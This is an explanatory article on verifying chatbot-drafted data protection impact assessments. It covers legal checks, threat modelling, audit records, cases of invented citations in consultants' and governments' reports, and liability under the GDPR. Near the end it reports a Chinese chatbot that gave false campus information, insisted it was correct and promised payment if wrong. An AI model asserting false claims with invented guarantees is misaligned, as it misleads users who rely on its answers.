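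The writer should check statements of law against the law itself. The special categories in Article 9 of the GDPR include data about health, religion and sexual orientation, but not location. The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) reproduces the list as tick boxes, so it takes a minute to find that a draft has wrongly listed location as a special category. A route can still reveal special category data, since weekly visits to a clinic may suggest a health condition, so the writer should correct the label without treating routes as harmless.

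The claim about heart-rate ads is harder to check. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions in Article 9, so a developer who read only the GDPR would probably accept the claim. But the Digital Services Act (DSA), another EU law, bars online platforms from using special categories of data for ads based on profiling. This ban applies even if the platform has a valid exception under the GDPR, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The public map might make the app an online platform, though the DSA exempts small companies from this rule. A developer without legal training should mark the claim as unresolved and ask a lawyer.

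Even a correct legal statement can leave out something the company needs to know. The draft rightly requires the company to consult the regulator if a high risk remains, but it omits how long the regulator can take to reply. Rijo (2026) explains in *DPIA* that the regulator has eight weeks, and six more in complex cases. A company that plans to launch next month would have to change its schedule.

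### Searching for what is missing

The checks so far cover only what the draft contains. To find missing risks, someone has to set the draft aside and examine the system itself. A person who has just read about strangers and data breaches will tend to look for similar risks, and a second search adds little if it misses the same issues as the first. The writer could do this search before opening the chatbot, or ask a colleague who has not seen the draft to do it.

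Following a method helps because people's own lists also tend to be narrow. At most companies, only disclosure of data and breaking the law are "top of mind", according to the Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks*. The AEPD says a common mistake is to consider only data breaches and other failures of confidentiality.

One method starts with a diagram of where the data goes. In the example, arrows run from the phone to the US servers, and from there to the public map, the ad supplier and the employers. The arrow to the employers is already a new finding, because the draft doesn't mention them. The searcher then checks each arrow for the seven LINDDUN threat types. In *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026), three researchers similarly used a data flow diagram to list the privacy threats in a chatbot for human resources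 departments, then reviewed the list with two practitioners from industry.

The table applies the seven types to the fitness app. Several of its questions are adapted from MDN's *Threat modeling frameworks and tools*, a guide for web developers.

| Threat type | Question | What the search finds | In the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking | Can outsiders connect a person's activity across services? | The advertising ID connects runs with activity in other apps | No |
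| Identifying | Can data without a name identify someone? | A route starts at the runner's front door | Yes |
| Non-repudiation | Does the app keep a record that someone may need to deny? | A run on a sick day stays on record for three years | No |
| Detecting | Can outsiders tell who uses the service? | The login page reveals whether an email address has an account | No |
| Data disclosure | Who receives more than they need? | Employers receive a weekly report on each employee | No |
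| Unawareness and unintervenability | Can people see, correct or stop the use of their data? | Employees cannot see or correct their reports | No |
| Non-compliance | Does each use have a valid legal basis? | Employees may not feel free to refuse, so their consent may be invalid | No |

A regulator's criteria can reveal different gaps. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU regulators that preceded the EDPB, published a checklist called *Criteria for an acceptable DPIA*. One criterion is that the DPIA records the personal data, its recipients and how long the organisation will store it. Anyone who tries to list the recipients will soon identify the ad supplier and the employers.

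PANELFIT's *Is there a standardized method for carrying out a DPIA?* groups these criteria under four headings: the description, necessity and proportionality, the management of risks, and the involvement of interested parties. The example draft doesn't cover whether the company could fund the app with ads that do not use personal data, or what runners or employees think. A developer using only LINDDUN might not find either gap.

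No single tool is enough for a high-risk system, even one made by a regulator. PPC Land's *Spain's AENA receives €1.8 million fine for airport facial recognition failures* reports that the Spanish regulator, the AEPD, criticised the airport operator Aena for assessing facial recognition only with the regulator's own GESTIONA tool. Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program* instead puts the fine at €10 million and reports that Aena is appealing. According to the AEPD's *Manual usuario GESTIONA RGPD*, the tool offers only a first estimate of the risk and makes none of the controller's decisions.

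### How long the checks take

The times below are estimates that assume the checker works at the company, can open the settings and contracts, and gets quick answers from colleagues. They include writing down the result, but not a lawyer's time on the heart-rate question.

| Kind of claim | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 7 | 5 | 35 |
| Law | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Risk | 3 | 5 | 15 |
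| Measure | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| **All claims** | **18** | **about 7** | **130** |

Adding an hour for the missing issues brings the total to 190 minutes. If each system claim took 15 minutes because the developer had to find the right person to ask, the total would rise to 260 minutes. Waiting for replies could spread the work over several days.

A full DPIA with 100 claims in the same proportions would take about 12 hours to check, plus the search for missing issues. If that search still took an hour and staff time cost €50 an hour, the check would cost about €650. The check would take far longer than the minute the chatbot needed, but its cost would be modest for a system that handles health data on a large scale.

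Most of the estimated time goes on finding evidence rather than judging it. In the news-article experiment by Irons and colleagues, people had the evidence in front of them. At their pace, checking all 18 claims would take 10 to 14 minutes. A company that keeps an accurate data map, with links to settings and contracts, could therefore make every later check much faster.

Having a chatbot guess the retention period saves no time, because the developer still has to look up the real one, and it adds the risk that nobody checks the guess. It is usually faster for the developer to write down the facts about the system first and give them to the chatbot. The chatbot can then suggest risks and tidy the wording, where its errors are easier to recognise as suggestions rather than facts.

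### When a sample is enough

A writer could save time by checking only some of the claims, but might miss the false ones. Suppose a draft has 100 claims, five of them false, and the writer checks 20 at random. The sample has a 32% chance of containing none of the false claims. If only one claim is false, the chance of missing it is 80%. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that the other claims are right. If the sample does contain a false claim, the writer has good reason to check all the rest.

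Checking a sample of claims works better for judging the source of a review than for approving the review itself. A privacy team that receives hundreds of low-risk reviews a year could check a few claims in each to learn which products or writers need more help. Sampling may also be enough for text the company checked in an earlier review, as long as the system and the law have not changed.

In a DPIA, somebody should check every claim that could change the decision to go ahead, especially claims that make the system look safer. The claims to check include those about who receives the data, how long the company keeps it, which law applies, and any measure that lowers a risk rating. Checking only a random sample could easily miss the 200-metre claim, which matters far more than whether the provider's name is right.

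Some claims may not be worth checking. If a sentence is too vague to be false, like the one about regular security reviews, the writer should replace or delete it.

### A record that someone else can audit

A note that "the team has reviewed this document" gives a later reader nothing to test. A useful record lets someone else repeat each check and see whether they get the same answer. Three entries for the example might look like this:

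| Claim | Evidence | Checker and date | Result | Check again when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing is off by default | New account in version 8.2, screenshot saved | App developer, 3 December 2026 | True | The sign-up screen changes |
| Hides 200 metres at each end | Version 8.2 shows full routes; feature on the plan for version 9 | App developer, 3 December 2026 | False: now "planned", maps team, March 2027 | Version 9 comes out |
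| Location is a special category | Article 9(1) GDPR | Privacy analyst, 4 December 2026 | False: sentence deleted | Article 9 changes |

The record should keep the failed and unresolved claims, since a list of only successes would hide the draft's errors. The last column is needed because a true statement can later become false. CEDPO wants the EDPB's template to list changes that trigger a new review, such as new purposes, recipients or transfers abroad.

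Whoever searches for missing issues also needs to record the search, including which threats they ruled out and why, so that a later reader can dispute their reasons. NIST's *Question 2*, part of a worked example about biological samples, is a good model. At one step, the samples go to a technician who is known to work on a particular disease, which could link the samples to that disease. The analysis identifies linking as the only relevant threat at that step and gives a reason for dismissing each of the others. For example, it dismisses detection as unavoidable because the sample has to be identifiable.

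The EDPB's standard template has fields for a version log and the people involved, and it requires a justification for each retention period. Completing the template does not verify the answers. A chatbot can write a convincing justification for a retention period that the system does not use, so the writer has to attach the evidence separately.

Of the 290 papers that Pan and colleagues surveyed, 205 dealt with analysing privacy policies and similar documents, but only 32 with producing them. The researchers call for tools that derive statements from a program's code and keep each statement traceable to that code. Such tools could reduce the work of checking settings, but a person would still need to read a contract with an employer.

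A careless writer could also invent the record or have a chatbot produce it. The simplest defence is for the data protection officer to pick two or three entries and repeat the work they describe.

### Signs of a pasted review

A reader who receives a finished review without such a record may wonder whether anyone checked it. Some features suggest that the writer pasted a chatbot's answer:

- The measures would suit any product, such as "regular audits" with no owner or date.
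- The text never names a database, supplier, team or setting.
- It cites laws that do not apply, such as the US law HIPAA for a fitness app sold in Europe.

Leftover text from the chatbot is a stronger sign. Privacy Track, a privacy-software company, has a glossary entry, *Article 35*, that should explain the GDPR's rule on DPIAs, but it begins, "The evidence provided does not contain any material describing Article 35", and goes on to discuss the constitution of India and New York's penal law. It looks very much like language-model output that nobody read before publication.

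The other signs have innocent explanations. Companies reuse old templates, consultants reuse text from one client to the next, and a cautious lawyer may list laws that probably do not apply. FC Barcelona's DPIA rated 14 of 17 risk categories as low and three as negligible, and the regulator found that it did not reflect how sensitive biometric data is. The club designed the process in 2022 and early 2023, and nothing in PPC Land's account suggests that a chatbot wrote the DPIA.

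Generic measures alone are weak evidence that a review was pasted from a chatbot. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all reviews are pasted, and that generic measures appear in 80% of those and 50% of the others. A review with generic measures then has a 62% chance of being pasted, up from 50%. The increase will be small whenever generic text is also common in reviews that people wrote themselves.

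Neither the presence nor the absence of these signs proves whether someone checked the review. A chatbot with access to the company's files can fill a review with system names and still get the retention period wrong. A developer may also paste in a generic paragraph and then check every word.

Ireland's data protection regulator receives complaints that members of the public have written using AI, and some are inaccurate, too broad or legally flawed. *A Record-Breaking Year*, the law firm William Fry's summary of the regulator's annual report, advises organisations to judge requests by their substance rather than their form. The same approach works for a suspicious DPIA. Asking the writer "Where did you find the retention period?" is more useful than asking whether they used a chatbot, because the reviewer can then check the evidence or find out that there is none.

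## What happens when unchecked AI text is discovered, and who is answerable?

When outsiders have found unchecked AI text in official reports, the organisations responsible have usually corrected it and kept their conclusions, and the penalties have been small. No public case appears to involve a DPIA, a PIA or any other privacy review. If one were discovered in the EU, the organisation that decides how to use the data would be answerable, even if a consultant or a chatbot had written the whole review.

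### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its rules for welfare recipients. The fee was A$440,000, or about US$290,000, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). Deloitte's 237-page report cited works that do not exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

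Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the problem when he read that a law professor there had written a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) quotes him as saying he "instantaneously knew" that AI had probably invented the book.

Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that a journalist sent the department a list of errors on 22 August 2025, seven weeks after the date on the report. The list included two non-existent books attributed to the professor, which Deloitte had cited on six pages. It also included a real article that Deloitte had cited under a false title. Only someone who knew the article would have noticed that it apparently argued against the point Deloitte cited it to support.

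Deloitte apologised at once and told the employment department that the errors were limited to poorly transcribed citations. On 2 September it told the finance department that it had used generative AI to complete citations and summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code, but complained that Deloitte had never told it about AI's role in the errors. Deloitte acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI.

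The department demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee. Rest of World, a technology news site, puts the refund at $290,000, but that is the whole fee in US dollars. Deloitte sent a corrected report on 26 September and maintained that its findings had not changed. In its covering letter, Deloitte said the new version discloses the use of AI on the computer code, but did not mention disclosing the AI work on citations, the likely source of the errors.

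### A health plan in Newfoundland and Labrador

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page plan to staff its health system, and published it in May 2025. Six months later, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations to papers that do not exist or could not be found. Deloitte had used one of them to support a claim that paying staff to stay costs less than recruiting and training new ones. Martha MacLeod, whom the citation listed as a co-author, said that her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for it.

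Deloitte said it had used AI only for "a small number of research citations" and was "fully responsible for the quality of our work", according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. The province kept the plan. A spokesperson argued that the plan's lasting value was a model for forecasting staff needs, which the citations did not affect. That may be true of the model, but the claim about paying staff to stay no longer had the study cited to support it.

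The province added AI rules to its contract templates ten days after the story appeared and introduced further safeguards in January 2026, according to Canadian Accountant. Bidders must now disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning".

A resident also complained to the province's accounting regulator, which opened an investigation but dropped it in May 2026. The province had signed its contract with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company outside the regulator's authority, not with Deloitte LLP, the registered accounting firm. Ricochet's *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* quotes the regulator as saying it therefore had no jurisdiction to consider the merits of the complaint.

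### Documents that governments published themselves

South Africa reacted more strongly, withdrawing its draft national AI policy on 26 April 2026 after publishing it on 10 April, according to WeeTracker's *AI-Generated Fake Citations In South Africa’s AI Policy Serve Major Blunder* (2026). A civil rights group counted at least six invented sources among the 67 in the bibliography. The researcher Damien Charlotin had flagged four with software he built to find such citations, according to Techdirt's *South Africa Used AI To Write Its Now Withdrawn AI Policy*.

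The minister promised "consequence management" for the people responsible for quality assurance as well as those responsible for drafting. In *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026), the law firm Fasken expects little change in the policy's direction because the 2024 framework it was based on still stands.

Rest of World also describes a 2025 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in which German researchers found 26 wrong footnotes out of 492. A supervisor who checked ten footnotes at random would have had about a 58% chance of finding nothing wrong.

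### Why the known cases involve citations

These cases cannot be used to estimate how common unchecked AI text is, because they include only text that outsiders were able to find. All four documents were public, and an invented citation is unusually easy to expose. A reader can search for the title or write to the supposed author, and software can now do much of the searching.

The GDPR does not require companies to publish their DPIAs, and most of the important errors in one would be harder to find. Suppose that someone outside the privacy team obtained the fitness app's DPIA:

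| Error | Who could find it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| An invented court case | Almost any reader | A legal database |
| A 96-hour breach deadline | A reader who looks up the law | The GDPR |
| A false 30-day retention period | Someone with access to the system | The retention settings |
| No mention of the reports to employers | Someone who already knows about them | A contract, or an employee's complaint |

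When a privacy review omits a risk, there is no text about it for a reader or a program to check. The omission might be discovered only after an employer used a weekly report against a sick worker and the worker complained. Even then, it would not show that a chatbot had written the data protection impact assessment. The lack of a public privacy case is therefore weak evidence that pasted reviews are rare or harmless. The first case may well involve a US federal agency, since those agencies have to publish their privacy impact assessments.

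A legal duty to supply evidence may encourage people to accept invented evidence. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), a US federal judge found that the health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on nonexistent citations. The citations appeared where the law required evidence. The EDPB's template, which requires a justification for each retention period, could create similar pressure.

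### What the controller must be able to show

Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes the controller responsible for following the law's basic principles and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it does. Article 24 also requires the controller to take measures to ensure, and be able to show, that its processing complies with the whole regulation. If a regulator asks how the fitness company knows that it deletes routes after 30 days, the company could answer with a dated check of its retention settings, but not with the chatbot's word alone.

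Regulators can fine a company for an inadequate DPIA even if no data has leaked. Article 83(4) sets the maximum at €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €40 million. The maximum doubles for breaches of the basic principles, such as keeping data for longer than necessary. Actual fines are usually far lower, because they have to be proportionate. FC Barcelona, for example, was fined €500,000.

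Regulators also have to consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent. Pasting in an answer that nobody checked looks a lot like negligence, but no regulator appears to have ruled on this.

Canada's privacy commissioner found a violation in a case where the company behind the image generator Grok Imagine had not completed a privacy impact assessment (PIA) before launching it, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The summary advises organisations to complete "a meaningful PIA" before going live. A PIA pasted together from unchecked chatbot answers would meet that deadline but might not count as meaningful.

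### Data protection officers and employees

If the controller has a data protection officer, Article 35(2) requires it to seek the officer's advice on the DPIA. The controller remains responsible and may go ahead against that advice. EU regulators' guidelines say it should then record its reasons in the DPIA.

A data protection officer cannot advise on the reports employers receive if the draft DPIA doesn't mention employers. The officer can ask for the evidence behind the description and state which parts of the DPIA they checked. Without that statement, an official may read "the data protection officer has reviewed this document" as confirmation that the 30-day retention period is accurate, when the officer only considered whether it would be lawful.

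GDPR fines for a bad DPIA fall on the organisation, so the employee who pasted the chatbot's answer is mainly accountable to their employer. A public administration scholar quoted in Medicine Hat News (2025) said that a Canadian government employee who submitted work based on false evidence would face a "reprimand at the very least".

Lawyers answer personally to the court for what they cite, whereas a developer who writes a DPIA normally has no comparable duty to anyone outside the company. In November 2026, The Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor in England had cited a case that did not exist, which apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the report (quoted in guestposter, 2026, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*).

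### Consultants

Many companies pay a consultant to write the DPIA, but the legal duty remains with the company. The law firm Matheson's *World Data Protection Day 2026* (2026) similarly concludes from a recent enforcement decision that controllers remain responsible for data processing they outsource.

The GDPR places some duties directly on processors, which are firms that handle personal data on a controller's behalf. A consultant who writes about a database without opening its records would not usually be a processor, so the regulator would pursue the client. The client would then have to try to recover its losses from the consultant under their contract.

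A client may not recover much from its consultant. The Australian department asked for less than a quarter of its money back, and Deloitte's letters carry a notice that a professional standards scheme limits the firm's liability. Suppose a consultant charges €20,000 for a DPIA under a contract that limits liability to the fee. If the client receives a fine as large as FC Barcelona's, it can recover at most 4% of that fine from the consultant, and some countries' laws may prevent it from passing on any of the fine.

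A client has more power before it pays. The Australian department could demand the last instalment back because the payment depended on a report that met professional standards. A contract for a DPIA could let the client withhold part of the fee until the consultant has supplied evidence for each claim about the system and the client has repeated a few of the checks. It should also require the consultant to disclose any use of AI. The client should find out which company is signing, since that decided the complaint in Newfoundland and Labrador.

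### The AI Act and California's rules

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bear on unchecked AI text. Article 4 requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff have sufficient "AI literacy". Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A general chatbot used to help write a DPIA would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not apply.

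The literacy duty is less settled. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage literacy. The resulting law, the AI Omnibus, also affects when parts of the Act apply, and the Maltese regulator, the IDPC, has updated the timetable on its *Artificial Intelligence* page. Anyone who cites Article 4 in a review should read the current consolidated text, because a chatbot could easily present the 2024 wording or the Commission's proposal as the law in force.

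Even the 2024 wording would probably lead to training courses rather than checks of individual documents. The physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after their training.

California's privacy rules are more likely to make a particular person ask for evidence. Since 1 January 2026, they have required many businesses to assess the risks of activities such as selling personal information or processing sensitive data. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess activities already under way. They must send the first summaries to the state privacy agency by 1 April 2028, and an executive must declare under penalty of perjury that the information is true.

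The executive probably won't have written the assessment, and the summary contains much less than the full document, so a false retention period might never appear in what the executive signs. But an executive who risks a perjury charge has good reason to ask staff how they know the assessment is accurate, and the agency can demand the full version.

### What regulators say about documentation

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the world's largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Between 2021 and 2025, it engaged with companies on about 180 AI products and services and reviewed thousands of pages of risk assessments and other documents. The Data Protection Commission (2026) reported that most of these engagements led to recommendations.

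The Data Protection Commission reports that much of this work is voluntary and takes place before launch. That may be another reason no pasted DPIA has become a public case. If the regulator's staff spot a weak assessment at this stage, the company can correct it privately.

Problems with transparency, which means telling people what happens to their data, came up in 72% of the supervision team's decisions, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. The regulator told companies that explaining the processing afterwards does not make up for failing to explain it beforehand. Similarly, a company that pastes unchecked AI text into a DPIA to meet a launch date, planning to correct it later, will have started the processing without a proper assessment.

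The regulator's annual report for 2025, which covers organisations more generally, lists the governance of AI tools and the handling of people's requests about their data as recurring concerns, according to MLex's *Failure to meet GDPR basics in Ireland is widespread, DPC report says* (2026). All three models in the PrivacyAkinator test covered such requests worse than any other subject. A company that already handles them badly is therefore unlikely to learn about the problem from a chatbot's draft.

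### Should the chatbot's provider share the liability?

The provider of a popular chatbot can correct an error for millions of users at once, and it knows much more about the model's weaknesses than they do. It also sells the product to people who cannot judge the answers. These are good reasons to make the provider pay for some of the harm. The usual reply is that the person who signed the review chose to rely on the tool and could have checked its answers.

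Cai argues in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, an article for the privacy association IAPP, that courts are increasingly holding providers responsible for managing the risk of hallucinations. That responsibility can be limited, as one of the cases shows. A student sued for compensation after a Chinese chatbot gave false information about a university campus, insisted that it was right, and promised to pay RMB 100,000 if it turned out to be wrong.

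The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI is not a legal person, so the promise did not bind the company. It also treated the chatbot as a service, for which the provider is liable only if it was at fault. The court found no fault because the provider had given warnings and taken steps to reduce hallucinations. The student also had not shown actual harm.

OpenAI won a similar argument in the US. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, and Walters sued for defamation. A court in Georgia ruled against him in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. In September 2025, however, a court in Hamburg issued an interim injunction against xAI after its chatbot, Grok, made a false claim about how the campaign group Campact is funded.

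If warnings protect providers, it matters whether the warnings are good enough. Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had not sufficiently warned users that ChatGPT's answers might be inaccurate, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT*.

A company that sued the chatbot's provider over a bad DPIA would probably have a weaker case than Walters. It would be a business customer, it would usually have accepted terms that include an instruction to check the output, and its fine would be for breaching its own legal duty. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software but compensates only individuals, for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, so a company could not use it to recover a fine.

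Whether the chatbot's provider should share liability also depends on the error. A provider could reasonably be expected to stop its chatbot from presenting a proposed 96-hour deadline as law. It cannot know how long the fitness app keeps routes, but it could train the model to leave a blank instead of inventing a figure. It can hardly be blamed if the chatbot omits the reports to employers because the developer never mentioned them.

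Article 82 of the GDPR lets a worker harmed by those reports claim compensation from the controller for damage caused by a breach of the regulation, without settling any of this first. The controller avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. If the company thinks the chatbot's provider should pay part of the compensation, it has to make that claim itself.
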